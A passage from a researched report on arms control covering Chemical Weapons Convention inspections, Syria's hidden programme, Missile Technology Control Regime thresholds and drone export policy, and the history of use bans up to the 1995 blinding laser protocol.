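|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for defence | Any declared production plant |
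| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals once used as weapons, or their ingredients, that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

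The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies that expect an inspection, lists the inspection thresholds. It says the scheme includes plants making unlisted chemicals because their equipment is versatile enough to also make toxic ones. Chlorine falls outside all four categories because it is neither on a schedule nor an organic chemical.

The schedules also restrict trade. Members may not send Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to a country outside the treaty, and they may sell it Schedule 3 chemicals only with a certificate of who will use them and for what. This gave countries with a chemical industry a practical reason to join. The four countries still outside the treaty are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

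### Inspecting a factory without learning its secrets

Each government collects declarations from its companies and sends them to the OPCW, which chooses the plants to visit by a formula that weighs risk and the date of the last inspection. According to the British guide, inspectors must give notice ranging from 24 hours before they enter the country for a Schedule 1 plant to five days before they reach a Schedule 3 or unlisted one. Two to four inspectors usually come. The company briefs them, they walk through the plant and compare its records with the declaration, and on some visits they take samples. They check whether the declared amounts are right, whether anyone is diverting chemicals and whether the plant is secretly making anything on Schedule 1.

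Chemical companies feared that inspectors would learn valuable recipes or the names of customers. The treaty addresses this through managed access, a set of rules that lets the host hide things unrelated to weapons. Staff may cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers. They may also ask the inspectors to set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so that an analysis doesn't reveal the rest of a company's formula. In return, the host must try to convince the inspectors in some other way that it isn't hiding anything illegal.

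In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 70 at plants that handle scheduled chemicals and 130 at plants that make unlisted ones. Several thousand plants that make unlisted chemicals are open to inspection, so at this rate an average one would wait decades for a visit. The British guide reports a much shorter interval, about three to four years, for Schedule 2 sites in the United Kingdom.

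The system also depends on national laws, because governments cannot make companies declare their chemicals without them. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025), 62 of the 193 members had only partial legislation or none.

### The inspection that no one has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, which was also the weakness of nuclear safeguards in Iraq before 1991. Challenge inspections are meant to close this gap. Any member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in that country, declared or not. The inspectors need to give only 12 hours' notice and may stay for up to 84 hours. The accused government cannot veto the visit, but the OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop it by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Managed access applies here too,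 so a government can protect unrelated military secrets.

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that members had never requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of alleged use since the treaty took effect in 1997. The United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty without asking for an inspection. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and inspectors who found nothing would appear to clear the accused. The accused government could also demand an inspection of the accuser in return.

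Syria offered an obvious occasion for a challenge inspection. On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed more than 40 people in Douma, near Damascus, and a week later the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the three governments should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research centre at Barzah, in 2017 and found no sign of a violation. A challenge inspection would have been more lawful than bombing, but it probably would not have found much, since the Syrian government would have controlled the roads to any site.

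Instead of challenge inspections, the OPCW has sent ad hoc missions, which members find easier to approve. It has sent them to Syria, Iraq, Britain and Ukraine, and to Malaysia, where two women killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with VX in 2017. Most of these missions went to places where someone had already used a poison, whereas a challenge inspection could expose a hidden arsenal before anyone used it.

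### The Australia Group

The treaty lets its members trade most chemicals with one another. A separate supplier regime, the Australia Group, controls exports more strictly. Australia proposed it after the UN's findings on Iraq, and the first members met in 1985. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it uses agreed lists of goods that need an export licence. The lists cover chemicals, equipment such as corrosion-resistant reactors and valves, and, since the early 1990s, germs and toxins. If one member refuses a sale, the others are expected to consult it before approving a similar one, so that the buyer cannot simply turn to another member.

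Countries outside the Australia Group have long objected that its export controls conflict with the treaty. Article XI bars treaty members from maintaining restrictions among themselves that hold back trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Iran, Cuba and Pakistan, among others, have argued that a country that accepts the OPCW's inspectors has earned the right to buy chemicals freely. The group's members reply that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and that they use licences to make sure they are not doing so.

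Syria's record supports the Australia Group's case for controlling exports even to members of the treaty. On paper Syria was a disarmed member from 2014, and a rule of free trade among members would have entitled it to buy the ingredients of sarin. The objectors are right that the group chooses its own members and that outsiders have no say in its lists. The group also leaves out China, a treaty member with the world's largest chemical industry. It was no help in stopping Iraq, which had already built its weapons industry when the exporters first met and soon began making more of the ingredients itself.

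### Destroying the declared weapons

Eight members declared chemical weapons, about 72,300 tonnes of agent in all. Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of it. Inspectors watched the destruction. The treaty's final deadline was 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. Disputes over whether to burn the agents or neutralise them chemically delayed the American programme for years.

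No earlier treaty had eliminated so much of an existing type of weapon under international inspection. The ban required states to destroy their chemical weapons, and inspectors let Russia and the United States see that the other was doing so. Some old weapons remain, including many of the chemical munitions that Japan left in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 it had declared.

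### What Syria kept

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs near Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. Syria joined the treaty on 14 September, under threat of American air strikes and after talks between Washington and Moscow. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. Ships carried them out of the country in 2014, during the civil war, and specialists destroyed them abroad.

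Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. WTOP News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria admitted to weapons at 26 locations, while the OPCW suspected there were about 100 more. From 2014, inspectors kept a list of unresolved questions about the declaration. The list grew to 26 questions, and by March 2026 they had settled only seven.

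Meanwhile Syrian forces went on using gas. They dropped chlorine from helicopters, and in April 2017 an attack with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. No amount of checking against the lists could have prevented the use of chlorine. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* concludes from the war that a government can give up sarin and mustard gas and still wage chemical warfare with industrial chemicals.

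Proving who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria was slow. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation in November 2017. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW voted, over Russian opposition, to let its staff identify the perpetrators. In their fifth report, in January 2026, its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The OPCW's only penalty against Syria was to suspend its vote and some other rights in 2021, the first time it had done this to a member.

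Inspectors got real access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government gave them documents and let them visit undeclared sites, and in November 2025 the OPCW reported that the old government had deliberately left important parts of its programme out of the declaration. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva (2026). Syria counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, which Defence24 reports were unfilled. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that in November they identified equipment probably meant for making or using chemical weapons.

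Even a willing government can lose track of weapons. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to keep them there until its team could travel safely. When the team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said that someone had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he does not expect his country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

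### Tear gas in Ukraine

The general-purpose criterion allows police to use tear gas on a crowd, while a separate clause forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. An army could otherwise use tear gas to drive soldiers out of a trench and then shoot them in the open. Members must declare the riot-control chemicals they hold, but the OPCW has no right to inspect these stocks regularly, so it cannot check that the chemicals stay with the police.

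Three OPCW missions to Ukraine in 2024 and 2025 confirmed that samples Ukrainian investigators had collected at the front contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukraine had asked the OPCW only to identify the chemical. A Ukrainian investigation, with OPCW help, looked into who had used it and concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a tear gas grenade on Ukrainian soldiers in September 2024 (Quell 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Ukraine counts about 14,000 similar incidents since 2022 and says soldiers needed medical care in 3,000 of them. Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

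The count of 14,000 comes from one side in the war, and the new report covers only one case in detail. The laboratory results are more reliable because two laboratories tested the samples independently. On 25 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop the alleged use and asked that the OPCW identify those responsible. The OPCW's standing mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria, and its members would have to vote for another.

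### A similar ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, also defines the weapon by purpose. Members may hold germs and toxins only in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful ends. But unlike the chemical treaty, the convention has no inspectors, schedules or required declarations. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

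The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and drug factories that worked on plague, smallpox and other diseases as weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States doubted this, but the treaty gave it no right to inspect the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and became the first of several defectors to expose the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

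The evidence is mixed on whether inspectors would have exposed Biopreparat. In January 1991 American and British experts, who already knew Pasechnik's account, toured four of its sites. They saw much for which they could find no innocent explanation, but their hosts denied everything. A standing inspection system would probably have raised suspicion years earlier, as one did in Syria, without settling the matter. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

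Biological weapons are also harder to monitor than chemical ones. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial, so inspectors learn little from the amount it holds. An army that wants to fight with gas needs tonnes of chemicals, and a factory that makes or buys them leaves records.

### Tonnes and grams

The chemical treaty's input controls, like proposed limits on AI compute, are designed to detect large quantities. Iraq used thousands of tonnes of gas, and a member doing the same today would have to hide a supply chain of that size from inspectors and suppliers. The poisoners in Salisbury needed less nerve agent than a perfume bottle holds. The input controls did not make their attack harder, because the smallest threshold for inspecting an industrial plant is 10 kg, but the attack still violated the treaty's ban.

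No routine inspection of a chemical plant is publicly known to have uncovered a secret weapons programme. Inspections may have deterred governments from using their civilian industry for weapons, or few governments may have wanted to do so. Inspectors have documented large-scale cheating by only one member, Syria, which hid its programme in military sites that it never declared.

Syria also offers some evidence that removing materials limits the harm, even when the owner cheats. After 2014 its forces used chlorine far more often than sarin, which is much deadlier, and none of their later attacks killed nearly as many people as the one on Ghouta. Other things had changed too, including the threat of American strikes and the course of the war. But Assad's government had lost about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and what it kept was not enough, or not usable enough, for it to fight with sarin as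 Iraq had.

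## What have missile technology controls achieved without a treaty?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the supplier regime for missiles and missile parts, has no inspectors and no binding text. Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United States and West Germany announced it in April 1987, after about four years of talks. They wanted to limit the spread of rockets that could deliver a nuclear weapon, and in the early 1990s they extended this aim to biological and chemical warheads.

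Each member applies the guidelines through its own export laws, and its own officials decide on each sale. Members tell one another which sales they have refused. Under a "no undercut" rule, the others then refuse the same item, so that the order doesn't go to a competitor. Nobody can punish a member that ignores the guidelines, but since 1990 American law has provided for sanctions on foreign companies that trade in controlled missile technology.

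Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime include Russia (joined 1995), Turkey (1997) and India (2016). China, Israel, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan are not members. China promised in 1992 to follow the regime's guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Israel follows them informally, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group.

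### Two categories of goods

Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major parts, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" these sales, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. Christopher Ford, then an American assistant secretary of state, stressed in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that a government can overcome the presumption if it has a compelling reason. But the guidelines prohibit selling factories for Category I systems, because the buyer could then make the systems and sell them to others.

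Category II covers goods with other uses, such as propellants, heat insulation and test equipment, and officials judge these case by case. It also includes complete drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller payload. Under the guidelines, officials should consider factors such as the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will get the goods. An item in neither category still needs a licence if the government warns the exporter that it may be intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological delivery system.

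The rules treat space rockets as missiles because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. They exempt manned aircraft, although many fighter jets can carry nuclear bombs. Arguments over drones later centered on that exemption.

### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

Export officials cannot see what a buyer intends, so the MTCR goes by a missile's payload and range instead. In *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), Tom Karako, a missile specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reprints an account of how officials chose the numbers. A Pentagon working group that met in June 1983 based the payload on a nuclear weapons laboratory's estimate that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state could build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. It based the range on a map of Korea, the smallest region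 where it expected such missiles to spread. The group chose what seemed about the shortest range that would interest a planner there who wanted to keep his launchers well back from the border.

A missile's range depends on its payload, however. A missile with a lighter warhead is moving faster when its engine stops, and its range grows roughly with the square of that speed. If a lighter warhead adds 15% to the speed, the missile flies about a third farther. The Soviet Scud carried about a tonne for 300 km. Iraq roughly halved the warhead's weight and lengthened the fuel tanks, and in 1988 it hit Tehran, more than 500 km from Iraqi launch sites.

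The same trade-off caused a long dispute with China over the M-11, a missile that could carry 800 kg for a little under 300 km. China said the missile fell below the control threshold. The United States replied that it could carry 500 kg much farther, and in 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by how far they could carry 500 kg. American intelligence agencies nonetheless concluded that Pakistan had received complete M-11s, which China denied.

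Engineers can also design a missile to stay just below the line. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. In the 1980s, a missile with that range and payload would have been of little use without a nuclear warhead, because it would probably have missed its target by hundreds of metres. The Iskander can hit a particular building. The controls still cover the heaviest and longest-range missiles, but the line no longer separates nuclear missiles from useful conventional ones.

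Such a limit can weaken when the buyer has a dangerous neighbour, as happened with a separate agreement between the United States and South Korea. In 1979 South Korea accepted a maximum missile range of 180 km. The United States later agreed to 300 km, then to 800 km in 2012, and the two governments dropped the limit in 2021.

### Condor II and South Africa's rocket

The best-known success is Condor II, a missile that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq began developing together in the 1980s. It was meant to carry about 500 kg up to 1,000 km. Argentina's air force ran the project, Iraq supplied much of the money, and companies in West Germany and Italy supplied much of the technology. West Germany and Italy were both founding members of the MTCR, so members first had to control their own exporters.

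In June 1988 American agents arrested Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born rocket engineer, for trying to smuggle missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt withdrew from the project soon afterwards. Argentina's president, Carlos Menem, wanted better relations with Washington and cancelled the missile in 1991. Argentina gave up the remaining parts for destruction and joined the MTCR in 1993. Iraq kept working on its own version until the Gulf War, after which UN inspectors destroyed the equipment.

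South Africa developed a large rocket with Israeli help and tested it in 1989. The government called it a space launcher, but it could also have carried the nuclear bombs South Africa had built. The United States imposed sanctions on the state arms company in 1991 and continued to object to the rocket after South Africa had dismantled the bombs. South Africa abandoned the rocket in 1993 and joined the MTCR in 1995.

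Export controls made the Argentine and South African missile programmes slower and more expensive, but both governments also had less reason to continue. Argentina had returned to civilian rule and was ending its rivalry with Brazil. South Africa's white minority government was negotiating its own replacement, and the Cuban troops its army had fought in Angola had gone home. Karako also counts Iraq among the countries where the controls stopped or reversed missile programmes, but the main causes there were defeat in war and inspections backed by the Security Council.

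The 500 kg and 300 km line has also been useful outside the MTCR. In 2004, American negotiators used it to settle which missiles Libya could keep when it gave up its weapons programmes, according to Karako's remarks in the CSIS discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025).

### North Korea, Iran and India

North Korea never belonged to the MTCR and had little to lose from American sanctions. Around 1980 it obtained Soviet Scuds, reportedly from Egypt, and copied them. It then sold missiles to Iran, Syria, Libya and others, and sold Pakistan a larger model.

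In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a freighter from North Korea, in the Arabian Sea and found 15 Scuds under sacks of cement. Yemen protested that it had bought them lawfully. The United States let the ship go, because no international law prohibited the sale. Suppliers that agree among themselves not to sell missiles have no right to stop anyone else from selling them.

Iran bought Scuds from North Korea during its war with Iraq, when it had few other ways to answer Iraqi missiles. It based its first medium-range missile on a North Korean design, then developed solid-fuel missiles that troops can launch with much less preparation. It has since supplied missiles to the Houthis in Yemen and to Russia, a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). The controls have thus failed to stop Iran from producing missiles and, later, from exporting them.

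India relied more on its own engineers. It used a stage from one of its space rockets in the Agni, a missile it first tested in 1989. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and a Russian company over a contract for an engine that burns liquid hydrogen. Russia then agreed to sell the engines without the technology to make them. India did not succeed in flying its own hydrogen-burning engine until January 2014.

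The controls seem to have delayed India by two decades, but mainly in launching satellites. The delay was in developing engines that burn liquid hydrogen, which boils at −253 °C, so an army can't keep a missile fuelled with it and ready to fire. India's Agni missile programme continued, and by 2012 India had tested an Agni with a range of about 5,000 km. It joined the MTCR in 2016.

Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) compares missile programmes and finds that the MTCR helped to end some, including those of Argentina, Egypt and South Africa, but only slowed others, including those of India, Iran and North Korea. Technology controls alone only delayed programmes. Programmes ended when the government also came under political pressure it could not ignore, or no longer saw a need for the missile. Similarly, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes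 under pressure from an ally they depended on.

A delay can still be useful. Argentina's government changed its mind about Condor II before the missile was finished, and giving up missiles its air force already had would have been harder. Ford defends the MTCR differently, arguing that its members showed more restraint than they otherwise would have and that the worst sales came from non-members. That is plausible, though he was a serving official describing his own government's policy.

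### How drones strained the rules

The MTCR covered drones from the start because a cruise missile is essentially a single-use unmanned aircraft. In 1987 few armies had large drones. The United States later built the Predator and then the Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kg and fly well over 1,000 km, far above the Category I threshold. The Congressional Research Service records American exports of Category I drones to only four countries, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all MTCR members. China sold armed drones to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others.

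In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km per hour as Category II. Cruise missiles and faster drones would have stayed in Category I. The proposal failed after more than two years of meetings, because any one of the 35 members can block a change. Ford did not name the opponents, but he complained of a "bellicose geopolitical revisionist", which seems to refer to Russia.

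On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change on its own by reinterpreting the guidelines so that slower drones no longer faced a presumption of denial. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, reports that American drone makers had lobbied for this for years. The White House argued that the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the MTCR and left American allies with inferior equipment. The Biden administration kept the policy.

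On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. An American official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

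Turkey, one of the two rivals the official named, belongs to the MTCR. Its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kg, so it falls outside Category I. But in 2023 a Turkish company agreed to sell Saudi Arabia the Akıncı, which can carry more than a tonne. The United States had earlier refused Saudi requests for large drones. The competition that led Washington to loosen its rules therefore came from an MTCR member as well as from China.

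### The argument over loosening

Karako thinks the controls have become self-defeating. After the United States refused to sell them weapons, allies such as South Korea and Turkey built their own arms industries, and other buyers went to China, which attaches fewer conditions. Iran and North Korea, once the targets of the controls, now arm Russia. He also argues that allies without good conventional missiles may decide they need nuclear ones. He would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies, while keeping strict controls on rivals.

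Part of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He attributes Ukraine's use of Turkish drones in February 2022 to MTCR restrictions on American ones. But the Turkish drones were TB2s, and the MTCR's presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone of that size. Washington had other reasons to refuse such exports, and it could have approved more of them.

Wilson and Swope (2025) make a similar complaint in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*. They argue that the United States turned a presumption of denial, which allowed exceptions, into a policy of refusal, even for allies' space rockets, while other members did not. South Korea, for example, turned to Russia for space technology.

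Defenders of the old reading worry about what other governments will do. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, said in 2020 that the American decision would let others ignore the restraints too. She also doubted that it would win many sales, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I does not cover. Five years later officials were still complaining about Turkish and Chinese sales, which suggests she was right about the market.

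Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that if members relaxed Category I for drones because armies used them in ordinary warfare, the same reasoning would later apply to ballistic and cruise missiles. In January 2025 the Biden administration told officials to be more flexible about exporting certain Category I missiles and space rockets, as well as drones, to selected partners. Karako now makes the argument for missiles that Van Diepen predicted. American limits on AI chip exports face a similar commercial objection, that foreign makers will fill the gap.

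The United States loosened its export controls further in 2026. In January the Commerce Department made it easier to export small civilian drones. On 13 August it dropped the licence requirement for exports to most countries of many drones that fly for less than three hours. It said universities around the world openly teach the relevant technology. It kept the missile controls on drones that can fly 300 km or more, according to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026).

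A week later a new space policy ordered the State and Commerce departments to update their export controls within 120 days to help American companies sell launch technology to allies. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* places the order in a trend that has run through three administrations. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), also from August, suggests that further changes to how the United States applies the MTCR "may be appropriate" for close allies. China, which had gained much of the market, by contrast tightened its export controls on drone engines and autopilots in October, according to Hoffmann (2026) in *This Week in Missiles, 29 October 2026*.

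## Why has the ban on blinding lasers held when earlier rules on new weapons broke?

Missile controls restrain the governments and companies that sell weapons, mostly in peacetime, whereas a use prohibition has to restrain an army in the middle of a war, when breaking the rule may look like the way to win. Before the Second World War, governments wrote several such rules for new weapons, and most were broken soon after the fighting started. The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers has held up better, but it required armies to give up much less.

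### Gas, submarines and bombers

At the 1899 Hague conference, governments agreed not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine toward the French and British lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. This excuse was weak because, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, Germany had already twice fired shells filled with chemical irritants, without effect, and the Hague rules also banned poison in general. Britain released chlorine that September, and both sides were soon firing gas shells.

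Tighter wording would have removed Germany's excuse for using gas, but Germany would still have had a motive to use it. By 1915 the armies were stuck in trenches, and their commanders did not yet know that gas would fail to end the deadlock. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead.

The rules for submarines failed because submarines could not follow them safely. Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and see its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine has no room for another ship's crew, and even a lightly armed merchant ship can sink a submarine on the surface. German submarines mostly obeyed the rules in 1914, but Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships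 only to stop and search them, which Germany accepted but Britain refused.

From February 1915 Germany sank ships around the British Isles without warning, including the liner *Lusitania*, on which more than 1,000 people died. American protests led Germany to return partly to the rules, but it abandoned them in 1917. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 nevertheless repeated the old rules. Hitler told his submarine crews to obey them in September 1939 but began allowing exceptions within weeks. In 1941 the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

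The Hague rules of 1907 protected "undefended" towns from bombing, but the term was open to dispute. Germany argued in 1939 that it could bomb Warsaw because the city had defences. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could reply in kind. That restraint was already weakening when German crews bombed central London by mistake in August 1940, the event usually blamed for ending it. After Germany bombed Rotterdam in May, Britain had begun to attack oil plants, railways and factories in German towns, with bombers so inaccurate that they hit whatever was nearby. After the mistake over London, Britain bombed Berlin and Germany began the Blitz, each believing that it was answering the other.

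Armies have mostly kept to one of the 1899 rules, the ban on expanding bullets, which flatten inside the body and make a larger wound. Police forces and hunters use these bullets because they bring down a target more reliably, so armies gave up a small but real advantage. The rule is also easy to keep, because a government complies when it chooses which ammunition to buy, and soldiers can't break it by getting lost at night.

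### Why armies kept gas in their depots

All the major powers entered the Second World War with chemical weapons. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas at some point in the war, but none of them used gas on a large scale in battle. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the ban would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it.

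The exceptions support the view that fear of retaliation was the main reason armies held back from using gas. Japan used gas in China, which had none, as Italy had in Ethiopia a few years earlier. Germany murdered people in gas chambers on an enormous scale but did not risk using gas against armies that could retaliate in kind. Churchill in 1942 and Roosevelt in 1943 publicly threatened to answer gas with gas.

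Armies were also poorly prepared to use gas. Few had the training and stocks for a large offensive with it in 1939, and it suited the new mobile warfare badly because attackers had to cross the ground they had just poisoned. The German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. Germany had secretly developed nerve agents, but Hitler's advisers wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. By the time either side was ready to use gas on a large scale, it had to assume that the other was ready as well.

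Moral objections seem to have mattered less to the leaders who decided whether to use gas. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded. In July 1944 Churchill asked his staff to consider drenching German cities with gas, and compared moral views of it to changing fashions in the length of skirts. His military advisers recommended against it because they doubted gas would be decisive and expected Germany to retaliate. But revulsion may have had an effect earlier, by making officers reluctant to build their plans around gas.

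Fear of retaliation can't fully explain why Britain and Germany didn't use gas on each other, because bombing cities also risked retaliation and both countries did it. Scharre and Lamberth draw on the economist Thomas Schelling to explain the difference. Enemies can recognise "no gas" as a line without negotiating, but "some gas" would raise questions about how much, where and against whom. The rules on bombing raised similar questions. Governments could also keep gas under central control, whereas bomber crews had to find their targets in the dark.

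### Reciprocity in 48 wars

The political scientist James Morrow examined violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. According to Lamberth and Scharre, he found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Treaties helped by making clear what restraint each side could expect from the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after the enemy had broken it, which Morrow attributed to their domestic institutions. But he concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

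Reciprocity can keep a rule in force until one side breaks it, but then the other side retaliates and the violation spreads. Rules that soldiers can break by accident are therefore fragile. Morrow's finding is weaker evidence for civil wars, where a government may face rebels who cannot reply in kind. His data also end before the laser protocol, and there has not yet been a blinding laser attack to retaliate for.

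### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies have used lasers since the 1960s, first to measure the distance to a target and later to guide bombs. Lasers can also blind people, because the eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto a tiny spot on the retina, making the beam about 100,000 times as intense there as at the front of the eye. The beam is silent and can do this damage in a fraction of a second.

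Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), but for years it found little support. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland offered a resolution against using lasers on people. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban.

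The US Army's lawyers argued against a ban in an opinion that appears in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). They reasoned that because soldiers may lawfully kill their enemies, the law cannot require that wounds heal when the war ends. They also considered lasers more humane than shells and mines, which blind people too and often kill them. They called a ban illogical because an enemy could lawfully blind soldiers riding on a tank while measuring the distance to it with a laser, but could not use a laser against a man walking ten metres away.

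Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC brought together doctors, officers, laser specialists and lawyers to test these claims. The strongest reply to the lawyers was that they should have compared blindness with the usual wound. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) reports that conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they wound, and that about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within 50 days. Doctors can do little for a burned retina, so the laser is far worse on this comparison. This reply does not answer the point about the tank, and the protocol kept the distinction that the lawyers found absurd.

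The campaign against landmines created the chance for a treaty on blinding lasers. Governments had agreed to hold a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines, and Sweden insisted that the conference also be free to consider new protocols. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

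Two weapons then made the danger look real. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair in South-East Asia. In its sales leaflet, the company said one major use was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy gunsights, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Peters reports a plan for about 2,500. By one estimate the United States had already spent more than $400 million on such lasers without fully fielding any.

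In January 1995 the United States was the only government at a preparatory meeting to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 31 August the army signed a production contract for its laser rifle. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and would support a treaty against them. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The Pentagon cancelled the rifle on 5 October.

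The conference adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October 1995, while its talks on landmines ended in deadlock. The protocol entered into force in 1998, and the United States ratified it in 2009.

### What the protocol says

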